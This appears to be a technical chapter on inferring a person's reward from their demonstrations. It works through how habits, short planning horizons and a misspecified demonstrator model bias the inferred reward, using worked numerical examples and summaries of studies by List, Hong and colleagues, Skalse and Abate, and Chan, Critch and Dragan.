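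A person who plans only a short way ahead gives no weight to anything further off, so their behaviour favours candidate rewards under which nearby things are valuable. How much planning a route takes depends more on the number of decisions than on the number of steps. A straight passage of twelve steps with a goal in view takes hardly any planning, while a goal behind six forks may take a lot. The designer can run a planner that looks only two, four or six decisions ahead and see whether its route changes. Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated that their players looked four to six moves ahead, though the later moves in these plans were probably vague.

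They also found that over five sessions against computer opponents, 30 people's planning depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move in all, and their attention lapsed less often. Data from 1,000 users of a phone app, each of whom had played at least 100 games, showed the same two trends. If other tasks are similar, a short warm-up won't make a maze with six forks easy. More thinking time may not be enough either. In a separate experiment, people with up to 20 seconds for a move planned further ahead than people with 5 seconds, but they also overlooked more and played no better. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, place the study in a long debate over whether expertise comes mostly from looking ahead or from recognising patterns. If it comes mostly from recognising patterns, practice in one layout might help little in another with different patterns.

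People can carry habits from the old environment into the new one. When Dubey and colleagues reversed the arrow keys in a game, players could still see the key and the door, but they took over a minute longer than players of the original game. In the maze, a person may walk to the blocked corridor out of habit. To anticipate this, the designer can apply the person's usual route unchanged to the new layout and see which candidate it resembles. The risk is probably greatest when the new layout looks like the old one. This is a reason against altering one hidden rule in a familiar layout, such as how often a move lands on a random square, even though Rolland and colleagues' theory shows that such a small change can be enough to identify the reward.

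Finally, a person may not notice an option, and the designer will conclude that they don't value it. Dubey and colleagues made a simple game with a robot, a princess and several rewards in hidden places. All 30 people who played it assumed the princess was the goal and went to her without exploring. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. To predict this kind of error, the designer can look at the layout from where the person will stand, note what is out of sight or looks unimportant, and plan the best route with those options removed. People also overlook things in plain view. Van Opheusden and colleagues' players gained 90 rating points over the five sessions, and the researchers attribute 46 to fewer lapses of attention and 36 to deeper planning.

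Each of these errors, except random slips, could make a person who values all three squares look like someone who values only the nearest. Their effects would add up, and the designer would underestimate how many things the person cares about. In another layout the errors might have opposing effects, so the designer has to work through them again for each layout. A single simulation could include several of them. Van Opheusden and colleagues' model combines random noise in the value of each position, a limited search, and a chance of missing some features of the board. After comparing it with 22 alternatives, they concluded that the search and the missed features were both essential for predicting people's choices.

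### How far practice removes a systematic error

If inexperience were the only cause of systematic error, enough practice would remove it. Economists have tested this by studying the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because one owns it. In a typical experiment, each person receives one of two items and may swap it for the other. Because the items are assigned at random, about half of the people should want to swap. But in a 1989 experiment by Jack Knetsch, 89% of those given a mug kept it, as did 90% of those given a chocolate bar. Nearly everyone would therefore have seemed to prefer mugs if a designer had given everyone a mug, and chocolate if the designer had given everyone chocolate.

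In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, List (2003) found that people in two real marketplaces behaved more as standard economic theory predicts when they had more trading experience. The most experienced dealers showed no endowment effect. In *The Endowment Effect in the General Population*, Fehr and Kübler (2022) offered participants in a German household survey the chance to swap a randomly assigned towel or notebook. Only 32% did, and swapping was related to whether people took part in the stock market. Both findings could mean that trading reduces the effect, or that people who find it easy to part with things are more likely to start trading.

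To separate these explanations, List assigned trading experience at random in a second paper, *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2011). He recruited 60 visitors to a sports card show near Chicago who did not normally trade. He gave half of them about $25 worth of cards and memorabilia, and a ticket in a $500 lottery for every trade they made. At the start, 10% of this group swapped the item they were given in the experiment, compared with 13% of the others. Five months later, the figures were 55% and 21%.

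The result suggests that experience itself can weaken the effect, but only 29 people in each group took the final test. List also points out that people rewarded for trading may have felt that the experimenter expected them to trade. If so, the practice replaced one bias with another. A designer who rewards people for particular actions during practice could cause the same problem.

*Endowment Effects in the Field* (Anagol, Balasubramaniam and Ramadorai, 2017), a much larger study, found that experience reduces the effect without removing it. It used data on 1.5 million investors in India, where lotteries sometimes decide who receives shares in a newly listed company. At the end of the month after listing, 62.4% of winners held the shares, compared with 1% of losers, who had received their money back and could have bought them on the market. Among investors who had taken part in more than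 30 such offerings, winners still held 27% of their allotment and losers 7%. This gap is about a third as large, although these investors had chosen how much experience to get.

Researchers disagree about what experience changes. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"*, distinguish uncertainty about which item to choose from uncertainty about trading itself, and suspect that the second matters more. If so, people who keep the mug may be wary of swapping rather than especially fond of the mug, and some practice at swapping could correct the error. In their laboratory, the effect faded with less experience than List's traders needed. But Anagol and colleagues found a substantial gap even among investors who made more than 30 trades a month, which unease about trading can hardly explain. A designer who gives people practice before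 a session should therefore measure how much of the error remains.

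## Calculating whether error cancels the gain

A designer who can estimate which errors an environment will produce, and how often, can calculate whether they outweigh the information the environment adds. The following example has only two routes and two candidate rewards, so it can be worked out in full. Its numbers are hypothetical.

The person has either reward A or reward B, and the designer thinks the two are equally likely. On each run, the person goes left or right. In the familiar environment, someone with reward A goes left with probability 0.6, and someone with reward B does so with probability 0.4. The designer has watched people there for a long time, so these figures already include the effects of any habits people have. In the designed environment, the demonstrator model predicts probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, but nobody has checked these predictions against behaviour.

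### The gain if the model is right

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, choose questions for a robot to ask by expected information gain. They write the gain in a form that is equivalent to the earlier formula but easier to use here:

gain = H(choice) − average over rewards of H(choice | reward)

The first term is the designer's uncertainty about what the person will do. The second is how unpredictable the person would still be if the designer knew the reward. For someone who goes left with probability p, this unpredictability is

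h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

In both environments, left and right are equally likely overall, so the first term is 1 bit. In the familiar environment, h(0.6) is 0.971 bits, so the gain is 0.029 bits per demonstration. In the designed environment, h(0.95) is 0.286 bits, so the gain is 0.714 bits, about 25 times as much.

The difference is just as large when measured in runs. If the designer guesses A when most turns go left and B when most go right, a single run in the designed environment gives the right answer 95% of the time. In the familiar environment, the designer needs about 65 runs to be right as often.

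### Random error

Suppose that unfamiliar controls reverse 30% of the choices in the designed environment, whichever way the person meant to go. Someone with reward A then goes left with probability

0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.68,

and someone with reward B with probability 0.32. If the designer knows the error rate, the gain is 1 − h(0.68), or 0.096 bits. The errors have destroyed about 87% of the information, but what remains is still more than three times what the familiar environment offers.

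If the share of reversed choices is e, someone with reward A goes left with probability 0.95 − 0.9e. This falls to the familiar environment's 0.6 when e is 0.35/0.9, or about 39%. Controls that reverse two choices in five are barely usable, so random error alone will rarely cancel an advantage this large, though a lower error rate would cancel a smaller one.

A designer who doesn't know about the reversals will still tend towards the right reward, because people with reward A go left more often than not as long as e is below 50%. But the designer will be overconfident. Each left turn should multiply the odds of A by 0.68/0.32, or about 2.1, but the designer multiplies them by 0.95/0.05, or 19. After seven left turns and three right turns, the designer puts the odds of A at about 130,000 to 1, when the evidence supports only about 20 to 1.

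The designer can avoid this by giving each environment its own error rate. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) does something similar with demonstrations that people give unguided and those they give after the robot has directed their attention to a particular feature of the task. The method assumes the same reward behind both kinds but fits separate reliability parameters. It tunes these parameters on simulated feedback, so a designer using this approach would still need to find out how often real people err in each environment.

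### A habit that the designer ignores

Now replace the reversals with a habit. With probability b the person goes left without thinking, because left has always been the right way to go, and otherwise chooses as the model predicts. The probability of a left turn becomes

- under A: b + 0.95(1 − b) = 0.95 + 0.05b
- under B: b + 0.05(1 − b) = 0.05 + 0.95b

The habit does no harm if the person has reward A, since it only adds left turns to behaviour that already favoured left. If the person has reward B, the habit produces evidence for the wrong reward.

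A designer who ignores the habit multiplies the odds of A by 19 for every left turn and divides them by 19 for every right turn, so the evidence favours A whenever left turns outnumber right turns. The evidence is expected to favour A for someone with reward B once 0.05 + 0.95b exceeds 0.5, which means b is above 0.45/0.95, or about 0.47.

At b = 0.6, a person with reward B goes left 62% of the time. Ten demonstrations contain on average 6.2 left turns and 3.8 right turns, a surplus of 2.4 left turns. The expected log odds are 2.4 × ln 19, or 7.07, which is odds of about 1,170 to 1 in favour of A. In ten demonstrations in the familiar environment, the same person makes on average six right turns and four left turns. Each turn there changes the odds by a factor of only 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so the surplus of two right turns gives odds of 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, in favour of B. The designer therefore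 ends up nearly certain of the wrong reward in the designed environment, but would lean weakly towards the right one in the familiar environment.

The designer would have done better to collect no data. Log loss measures, in bits, how far the designer's probability for the true reward falls short of certainty. With no data, the probability is one half and the loss is 1 bit. After ten runs in the designed environment, the loss is close to zero if the person has reward A but averages at least 10 bits if the person has reward B, so the average over the two cases is at least 5 bits. *Human irrationality* reports that in simulations with 64 candidate rewards, treating a systematic error as noise could also lead to a worse log loss than keeping the prior.

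The average evidence changes direction at b = 0.47, but in a short study the harm starts at a lower value. At b = 0.37, someone with reward B goes left 40% of the time in either environment, and there is about a 17% chance that most of their first ten turns go left. Six left turns out of ten would lead the designer to favour A at 2.25 to 1 in the familiar environment and at 361 to 1 in the designed one.

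### A habit that the designer knows about

Suppose the habit operates half the time and the designer knows it. With b = 0.5, the probability of a left turn is 0.975 under A and 0.525 under B, or 0.75 overall. The gain is therefore

h(0.75) − ½[h(0.975) + h(0.525)] = 0.811 − ½(0.169 + 0.998) = 0.228 bits,

which is still about eight times the gain in the familiar environment.

Most of this information comes from the right turns. The habit can explain a left turn, so a left turn now multiplies the odds of A by only 0.975/0.525, or 1.86. A right turn still divides them by 0.475/0.025, or 19, because the habit never produces a right turn. The habit would have to operate about 92% of the time before the gain dropped to 0.029 bits. If the designer ignores the habit, the evidence points the wrong way once the habit operates 47% of the time.

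The designer doesn't need to know the habit's strength precisely. Suppose the habit operates 60% of the time and the designer assumes 20%. Each left turn then multiplies the odds of A by 0.96/0.24, or 4, and each right turn divides them by 19. For a person with reward B, ten runs give expected odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of B, whereas ignoring the habit gives 1,170 to 1 in favour of A. In *Human irrationality*, simulated robots that assumed the right type of error but the wrong strength also often inferred rewards better than robots that assumed the Boltzmann model.

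Getting the direction of the bias wrong is much worse. If the designer allows for a 20% habit of going right, each right turn loses most of its weight while each left turn keeps all of it, and the expected odds in favour of A rise to about 440,000 to 1. A designer who only vaguely expects people to be biased therefore can't yet correct for it.

A known error can even reveal more than perfect behaviour would. *Human irrationality* simulates a driver merging into traffic, with four candidate rewards that differ in how much the driver cares about speed. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, all four rewards led to nearly the same manoeuvre, so the designer learned almost nothing. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, a strong preference for speed led to overtaking by leaving the road, and a designer who knew how far ahead the driver planned could remove about half of the initial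 uncertainty about the reward. The habit in the two-route example can only reduce the information, because it does not depend on the reward.

### Assuming more noise than the model predicts

A designer who suspects a bias but can't tell its direction could treat every choice as weaker evidence, for example by using the cautious figures of 0.6 and 0.4 in the designed environment as well. With a 60% habit and reward B, ten runs then give expected odds of 1.5 to the power 2.4, or 2.6 to 1, in favour of A. These odds favour the wrong reward, but they are weak enough for other evidence to correct. A hundred runs would give about 17,000 to 1, so the caution, like a lower β, only delays strong confidence in the wrong reward.

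*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) tests this remedy in simulations. Simulated people accepted or refused gambles from a set of 200, and the analysis assumed that they chose by expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. When they did, picking the most informative gamble each time led to accurate predictions sooner than picking gambles at random. When they instead followed prospect theory, which describes real choices better, the informative gambles led to worse predictions than random ones. The harm was smaller when the analysis assumed noisier choices.

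Sloman and colleagues point out that the protection weakens the conclusions that limited data can support. In the two-route example, if there is no habit, ten runs in the designed environment would give expected odds of about 320 billion to 1 in favour of the true reward under the model's own figures, but only 38 to 1 under the cautious ones. A designer who always used the cautious figures would have little reason to build that environment.

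### How many demonstrations before bias matters

So far the designer has been choosing between two rewards. Suppose now that the designer wants to estimate a number, such as how much the person values the second goal in a maze when the nearest is worth 1. For an average of n independent demonstrations,

mean squared error = variance / n + bias².

The variance measures how widely estimates from single demonstrations scatter. The bias is the distance between the true value and the value that their average approaches as n grows. Only the variance term shrinks with n. *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design* (Box and Draper, 1959) began a long line of statistical work on choosing experiments with both bias and variance in mind.

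As another constructed example, let the variance be 4 in the familiar environment and 0.4 in the designed one. The familiar environment has no bias, while the designed one has a bias of 0.3, or 0.09 when squared. The two errors are equal when

4/n = 0.4/n + 0.09, so n = 3.6/0.09 = 40.

| Demonstrations | Error in the familiar environment | Error in the designed environment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.130 |
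| 40 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.094 |
| 400 | 0.010 | 0.091 |

The designed environment is better with fewer than 40 demonstrations, despite its bias, and worse with more than 40. Designers turn to new environments mainly because demonstrations are scarce, which is also when some bias is worth accepting.

The break-even number of demonstrations is the difference between the two environments' variances divided by the difference between their squared biases. Halving the designed environment's bias to 0.15 would raise the break-even number from 40 to 160. If behaviour in the familiar environment is just as biased, as it may be when people act out of habit, the designed environment is better for any number of demonstrations.

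The designer can't detect the bias by checking whether the demonstrations agree. After 400 runs in the designed environment, the standard error of the average is about 0.03, but the average is off by 0.3.

The formula has only two terms because scatter is as likely to raise the estimate as to lower it, so on average it neither adds to nor offsets the bias. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, show that this doesn't generally hold for misspecified models. They divide the error in a model's predictions into the error of the best version of the model, the distance between that version and the one the designer has learned, and an interaction between the first two terms, which can increase or reduce the total. The choice of data affects the distance and the interaction, but not the error of the best version. Standard information gain doesn't account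 for the interaction, or for whether the chosen data resemble the situations where the designer will use the model.

### When the familiar environment can never separate the rewards

The break-even of 40 depends on the familiar environment giving the right answer eventually, which the maze with three goals may never do.

Suppose the second square is worth either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the familiar maze gives no evidence about which. The designer's best guess is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 in either case, so the squared error is 0.25 after any number of demonstrations. If a designed maze has the variance and bias of the last example, its squared error is 0.4/n + 0.09, which is below 0.25 from the third demonstration on. Only a bias greater than 0.5 would make the designed maze worse in the long run, because more demonstrations reduce neither its bias nor the familiar maze's ambiguity.

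Villin and colleagues prove a bound that includes both. They measure error by the reward an agent loses when it plans with the inferred reward instead of the true one. For small errors, this loss grows roughly with the square of the error in the reward, so the bound has the same shape as the formula for mean squared error. One part shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations, another reflects the demonstrator's departure from the best behaviour, and a third reflects what none of the available environments can reveal. More demonstrations reduce only the first part, and the designer can reduce the third only by adding different environments.

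Their treatment of the demonstrator's errors covers only someone who is slightly mistaken about the goal, or whose choices are more or less random than the designer assumes. In the second case, the limit on the added loss grows with the square of the proportional mismatch, so a 20% error in the assumed reliability allows four times as much added loss as a 10% error. But the proof requires a single, slightly wrong reward to explain the person's behaviour in every environment, so it may not cover a habit that misleads people only in the new layout. Hong and colleagues study misspecification more generally, but they set aside permanent ambiguity by assuming that the data determine a unique reward.

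Mean squared error also doesn't capture a practical difference between the two problems. Suppose the familiar environment in the two-route example gave no information, and the designer ignored a 60% habit in the designed environment. After many runs, the designer would be right half the time in either one. In the familiar environment, the designer would still be at even odds and know to look for better evidence, but in the designed environment, the designer would be sure of A whatever the person wanted.

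### What the examples assume

The most important assumption in these calculations is that the demonstrations are independent, so that once the reward is fixed, a mistake on one run doesn't make the same mistake more likely on the next. Habits often violate this. Suppose 60% of people go left on every run and the other 40% never act out of habit. A person with reward B who makes ten runs then has a 60% chance of going left every time, which gives odds of about 6 trillion to 1 in favour of A. Otherwise the most likely result is ten right turns, which would give the same odds in favour of B. The average log odds still correspond to 1,170 to 1, but hardly anyone would produce a result near that.

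Knowing how common the habit is doesn't help much if the designer wrongly treats it as independent from run to run. With a 50% habit, the designer would multiply the odds of A by 1.86 for each of ten left turns, reaching about 490 to 1. But if half of all people always go left, ten left turns from one person support A at only 1.6 to 1, because half of the people with reward B would do the same. Spreading the ten runs over ten people would make the mistakes independent, but it would help only if all ten had the same reward.

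Dependence also changes the sample-size calculation. If the errors in any two of a person's demonstrations have correlation ρ, the variance term becomes

variance × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n,

which never falls below variance × ρ. With a correlation of 0.2, 40 demonstrations from one person are worth only about 4.5 independent ones. If the correlation is the same in both environments, anything above 0.025 is enough to remove the break-even at 40, because the familiar environment's larger variance then outweighs the other's bias at every n. The correlation may well be higher in the familiar environment, where people repeat themselves as the commuter did. In that case, assuming independence makes the familiar environment look better than it is.

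The examples also keep the designer in one environment throughout. Sloman and colleagues note that choosing each observation based on earlier ones makes the observations depend on one another. If the model is wrong, a misleading first run can then affect which environment the designer chooses next.

Error rates can also change over time. If a 60% habit drops to 20% after five runs, ten runs from a person with reward B contain on average 4.3 left turns and 5.7 right turns. The expected odds are about 62 to 1 in favour of B, although the first five runs alone favoured A.

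Finally, the calculations assume that the true reward is among the candidates, that a run costs the same in both environments, and that the designer can choose only between these two environments. A third environment, less unusual than the designed one, might do better than either. The calculations also assume that the sizes of the habit and the bias are known. In a real study these are the hardest numbers to obtain, because measuring a bias requires behaviour for which the designer already knows what the person wanted.

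## How a wrong model of the demonstrator distorts the inferred reward

Designers rarely know how biased a person is, so the demonstrator model they use to infer the reward is usually at least slightly wrong. Hong and colleagues find conditions under which a slightly wrong model leads to only a slightly wrong reward, and they expect better models to bring better rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude instead that very mild mismatches can lead to very large errors. Both conclusions rest on theorems, and they differ because the theorems make different assumptions and measure error differently.

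### A small mismatch with a large effect

Hong and colleagues describe the reward with a list of numbers, θ, such as the values of the three goals in the maze. The designer chooses the θ under which the demonstrator model gives the observed actions the highest probability. The reward error is the squared distance between this estimate and the true θ. For the mismatch between person and model, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

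Σ p(a) ln [ p(a) / q(a) ],

where p(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, q(a) is the probability that the model predicts, and the sum runs over all the actions. The divergence is zero if the two agree. If a person goes left half the time and the model predicts 62%, it is 0.031.

The paper's Theorem 2 shows that even a model very close to the demonstrator can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. It covers environments with continuous actions, such as how hard to fire an engine. For any model, any set of demonstrations and any divergence above zero, there is a possible demonstrator who stays within that divergence of the model in every situation and under every reward, yet for whom the squared reward error is more than half the largest that the candidate rewards allow. The error isn't due to unlucky sampling, because the demonstrations consist of the actions this demonstrator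 is most likely to take.

In the paper's example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Low numbers are worth more if θ is near 0, and high numbers if θ is near 1. The person picks 1, so the designer infers that θ is near 1. But suppose that people with θ near 0 enormously overvalue a tiny interval around 1. A pick of 1 then fits a θ near 0 better than it fits any other value of θ. This bias hardly affects the divergence, because the interval is so narrow that even these people seldom pick a number in it.

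Hong and colleagues doubt that anyone behaves like this, since the quirk would have to affect exactly the actions that the designer observed. The construction also requires continuous actions. At a fork with two exits, a person can't favour the left exit much more than the model predicts without diverging noticeably from the model.

### How sharply behaviour responds to the reward

Theorem 3 is the optimistic result:

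expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence.

The average covers only the situations the person visits, and only the person's true reward. The constant c measures how sharply behaviour responds to the reward. As θ moves away from its best-fitting value, the average log-probability of the demonstrations must fall by at least c/2 times the squared distance. Hong and colleagues call this condition strong log-concavity and require it of both the model and the person's actual behaviour.

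The bound limits how far the designer's estimate can be from the true reward. Because the model is wrong, even the true reward predicts the person's behaviour imperfectly, and the divergence measures the size of this error. The estimate is the reward that fits the behaviour best. A reward very far from the estimate would fit worse than the true reward does, so the true reward can't be that far from the estimate.

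At a fork, let θ be the amount by which left is better than right, between −1 and 1, and let the designer assume β = 1. The sharpness of the response is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of going left. Suppose left is really better by 0.5. The model predicts 62% left turns, but the person leans right as if right were worth an extra 0.5, so they go left half the time. The designer sees an even split and infers that θ is zero, a squared error of 0.25. Over the whole range of θ, p(1 − p) is at least about 0.15 for both the model and the person, so c is 0.15 and the bound on the squared error is 2 × 0.031/0.15, or 0.41.

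The guarantee weakens quickly when the reward has little influence on behaviour. In the star layout, the fork is twelve steps from the coloured squares, so discounting shrinks any difference between them to 0.28 of its size. With β = 1, c can be at most 0.25 × 0.28², or about 0.02. A divergence of 0.031 would give a bound of at least 3.1, which is almost useless because the squared error can never exceed 4.

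An informative environment offers some protection against a wrong model because c is larger where different rewards lead to clearly different behaviour. But once people almost never choose the worse passage, their choices no longer show how much better the other one is, and c falls again.

Hong and colleagues' theorem is easy to extend to comparisons between environments, though they don't use it that way. If a new environment doubles c and triples the divergence, the bound rises by half. It falls only if c grows by a larger factor than the divergence, so a designer would have to estimate both.

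Even then, the comparison is between upper bounds on the error, so the environment with the higher bound may have the lower error. Suppose the person in the fork example leans right at half of the forks and equally far left at the other half. The bound barely changes, from 0.41 to 0.38, but the squared error drops from 0.25 to about 0.001 because the errors almost cancel. The divergence measures how far behaviour departs from the model, but not whether the departures favour one candidate reward.

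The paper also bounds the divergence for two biases, short-sightedness and false beliefs about where actions lead. The bounds establish that the divergence shrinks to zero as the bias does, but they are very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound on the divergence is 800 times the error in the person's beliefs. Guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.031 would require the believed probabilities to be right to within about 0.00004.

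### Where the guarantee fails

Strong log-concavity rules out cases where an action becomes less preferred as a reward rises and then more preferred again. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, and who shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. But in their grid of nine squares, going up from the centre is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, and not in between. Someone who goes up could have a θ of 2 or of 8, so a small mismatch might move the estimate from one to the other. A designer can check a planned layout for this by raising each value in a simulation and seeing whether any move stops being preferred and then becomes preferred again.

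The theorem also assumes that the data determine a single best-fitting reward, and designers build new environments largely because data from the familiar one don't. In the maze with three goals, c is close to zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem can therefore help a designer judge an informative environment, but it cannot show that an ambiguous familiar one is safer.

The same assumption rules out sampling error, because it means that the true reward fits the demonstrations best under a correct model. With only ten runs, another reward will often fit slightly better by chance. A designer with few demonstrations has to account for this error as well as the error caused by the wrong model.

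### Experiments with grids and Lunar Lander

Hong and colleagues first tested the theorem on three small grids containing a goal worth 3, a nearer waypoint worth 1, and lava. Moves went astray 30% of the time. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated this risk and headed for the goal even when the waypoint was much closer and safer. Others were short-sighted and went to the waypoint instead. In both cases the reward error rose with the divergence, but less than proportionally.

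The grids differed only in the position of the waypoint, but the same false belief about stray moves distorted the inferred reward most in one of them. The divergence also rose fastest in that grid, so it predicted the reward error better than the size of the false belief did. A designer who knows that people underestimate a risk still needs to work out how much this changes their behaviour in each layout.

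The second test used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires engines to steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The pad is normally in the middle, but Hong and colleagues made three versions with it in different places and treated its horizontal position as the unknown reward. Some simulated pilots misjudged how much acceleration their engines produced. Others had stopped training early, so they were the simulated demonstrators most like a person new to the task. The error in the inferred position again rose less than proportionally with the divergence.

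Ten people then played a version with simpler controls, and the researchers trained a program to imitate their combined runs. The players generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, particularly in the two versions where the pad was away from the middle. A designer who assumed they were skilled would probably have inferred that the pad was closer to the middle than it was.

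To see how much a better model helps, the researchers started with a model of a near-optimal pilot and gradually mixed in more of the imitation program. The inferred position became more accurate as the model came closer to the human data, and a small mismatch never caused a very large error.

This is encouraging, but the demonstrator in the test was the imitation program, not the ten people. The final model therefore matched the demonstrator exactly, which no model of real people will do. The researchers also knew where the pad was when they recorded the flights, and a designer can be sure of knowing the goal only by assigning it. The experiment also doesn't show that unfamiliarity caused the crashes. Reaching a pad away from the middle requires a longer sideways flight, which gives a mistake about gravity more time to affect the flight, and nobody compared practised with unpractised players.

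### Why Skalse and Abate find IRL so sensitive

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) identifies exactly which mismatches the standard models tolerate when the designer has unlimited data from one environment. If the designer wants only a reward that leads to the right best behaviour there, the Boltzmann model tolerates any pattern of mistakes, as long as the person chooses the best actions more often than any others in every situation and never completely rules out an action. The two-route example fits this condition, because the evidence began to count against the true reward when the habit made the wrong turn more common than the right one. A model that assumes people always act optimally tolerates no mismatch.

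The designer often wants a reward that ranks every way of behaving correctly, not just one that identifies the best, since a robot may have to choose between options that are all second-best. The only mismatch the Boltzmann model tolerates in this case is a wrong β. Nearly every model fails if the designer is wrong about how the person discounts the future or where actions lead. No standard model, even a correct one, guarantees that the inferred reward will identify the best behaviour once the rules of the environment change.

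These results treat any difference between two rankings as a failure. Skalse and Abate (2024) instead measure how much the rankings differ. Their distance is 0 when two rewards rank all ways of behaving identically, 1 when the rankings are opposite, and about 0.5 when the rewards are unrelated.

Skalse and Abate object to squared distance because it can be large for rewards that agree completely and tiny for rewards that disagree completely. For example, doubling every value changes the squared distance but leaves all choices the same. At the fork, someone with β = 1 goes left 50.25% of the time if left is better by 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if right is better by the same amount. A bias of half a percentage point is enough to make one of these people look like the other. The squared error from confusing them is only 0.0004, but because they want opposite things, the error on Skalse and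 Abate's measure is 1, the largest possible.

Requiring rewards to be large does not rule out weak preferences, because a reward can contain large numbers and still express only a slight preference if most of it consists of bonuses and penalties that cancel along every route. Skalse and Abate prove that if behaviour varies continuously with the reward in a model, as it does in the Boltzmann model, then the model cannot guarantee a small error in the inferred reward, however small the change in behaviour.

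A wrong discount factor causes a similar problem. Suppose a person can walk to a square directly or through a middle square, and we add 90 to the reward for entering the middle square and subtract 100 from the reward for leaving it. The penalty comes one step later, so a person with a discount factor of 0.9 counts it as 90. The two changes cancel, and the person behaves as before. With a discount factor of 0.89, the penalty counts as 89 and the detour gains 1, which could change the best route. An observer cannot tell from the person's behaviour whether the reward includes these changes, but a designer who assumes 0.89 will reach different conclusions depending on whether it does. Larger bonuses and penalties can make this effect arbitrarily large, so the worst-case error is at least 0.5 however close the two discount factors are.

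The same holds for mistaken beliefs about where actions lead, which are among the most likely errors in an unfamiliar environment. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid where a move to the right ends on the square straight ahead or on either diagonal square, with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each of these squares, while another gives −1 for the square straight ahead and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 per move, so someone who knows the grid is slippery behaves the same under either. If moves always went straight, the first reward would favour going right and the second would discourage it.

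| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate rewards | A list of numbers (just one in the experiments) | Any reward for any move, unless the designer restricts them |
| Reward error | Squared distance between the numbers | Difference in how rewards rank all ways of behaving |
| Size of mismatch | Average under the true reward | Any mismatch, with the worst candidate reward |
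| More than one reward fits the data | The theorem excludes this | The theorems allow this |

How much a designer should worry about a wrong model of the demonstrator depends mostly on the candidate rewards. If the only unknowns are the values of three goals, no candidate has a bonus of 90 and a penalty of 100 on the same square. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the candidates may remove some of their counterexamples. In their 2023 paper, they note that a wrong discount factor does no harm if only a single move earns any reward, because discounting then doesn't change which behaviour is best. Restricting the candidates helps only if the true reward is still among them.

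Near-ties remain a problem even with few candidates. A robot that takes the wrong passage at the fork loses only 0.01, but it would lose 10 if it repeated the choice a thousand times. Hong and colleagues concede that some environments can amplify small errors in the reward in this way, so they don't try to bound the loss in an environment they know nothing about.

### When reliability changes with familiarity

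Skalse and Abate found that a wrong β doesn't change how the inferred reward ranks ways of behaving in a single environment. Villin and colleagues show that a wrong β only rescales the reward, so if the person is half as reliable as the designer thinks, every difference in value comes out half as large. This rescaling would count as an error under Hong and colleagues' squared distance, but a robot that maximises the rescaled reward in the same environment would behave the same.

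A wrong β does more harm if the person is less reliable in a new environment than in a familiar one. Suppose the reward for red is 1 higher than for blue, and the reward for blue is 1 higher than for green. The person chooses between red and blue in a familiar maze, and between blue and green in a new one. The designer assumes β = 1 in both mazes, but the true value is 1 in the familiar maze and 0.5 in the new one. With enough demonstrations, the designer correctly infers a difference of 1 between red and blue, but infers a difference of only 0.5 between blue and green.

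The inferred reward still ranks the three squares correctly, but it gets the trade-offs between them wrong. Suppose a robot can either fetch blue for certain or take a gamble with a 40% chance of red and a 60% chance of green. The gamble is worth 0.2 less than blue to the person but 0.1 more than blue under the inferred reward, so the robot gambles. As with the error rates in the two-route example, the remedy is to use a separate value for each environment.

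### When a known bias reveals more than perfect behaviour

The problems so far come from errors that the designer's model leaves out. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan also tested errors that the designer models correctly. The driver who overtook by leaving the road came from their simulations. They altered the standard equation for planning ahead to produce eight kinds of error, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They then simulated demonstrators in 20 small random environments and calculated how much the designer learned from each demonstrator.

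Seven of the eight kinds of error could make behaviour reveal more about the reward than perfect behaviour did. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses. This comparison used the most favourable strength of each error, and many other strengths made inference worse, so it does not show that errors typically help.

A demonstrator's error helps reveal the reward when it makes behaviour depend on something that a perfect planner would ignore. One of the simulated grids contained a large reward behind a hole and a smaller reward nearby. A perfect planner always walked around the hole to the large reward, whether the smaller one was worth 1 or nothing. A planner who looked only five steps ahead went for the smaller reward whenever it was worth anything, and so revealed whether it had value. The paper also proves that in some environments perfect behaviour reveals nothing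 about the reward, while some form of irrational behaviour reveals it completely.

The effect can be large in the driving simulation. With a second method of inference, the similarity between the true and inferred rewards (where 1 is a perfect match of direction) was 0.999 when the driver planned three steps ahead, but only 0.35 when the driver planned seven steps ahead.

The same short-sightedness misleads a designer who doesn't model it. In another version of the grid, a person who looks at most four steps ahead goes to the smaller reward because the larger one is out of range. A designer who assumes the Boltzmann model concludes that the smaller reward is worth nearly as much as the larger. Across the random environments, using the wrong model harmed the inference far more than the person having one bias rather than another. But a designer who modelled a fixed planning horizon as steep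 discounting, or the reverse, still inferred the reward better than one who used the Boltzmann model.

A designer who knows how far ahead people plan could therefore put a modest reward within their range and a larger one beyond it, and learn about the modest one. The paper also suggests training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate. Neither idea has support from human data, since every demonstrator in the study was a program. The researchers explain that they could not assign people a type of irrationality and had no independent way to find out what real participants valued. Asking them would have required another model of how their answers relate to the truth.

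### Why behaviour alone cannot separate reward from bias

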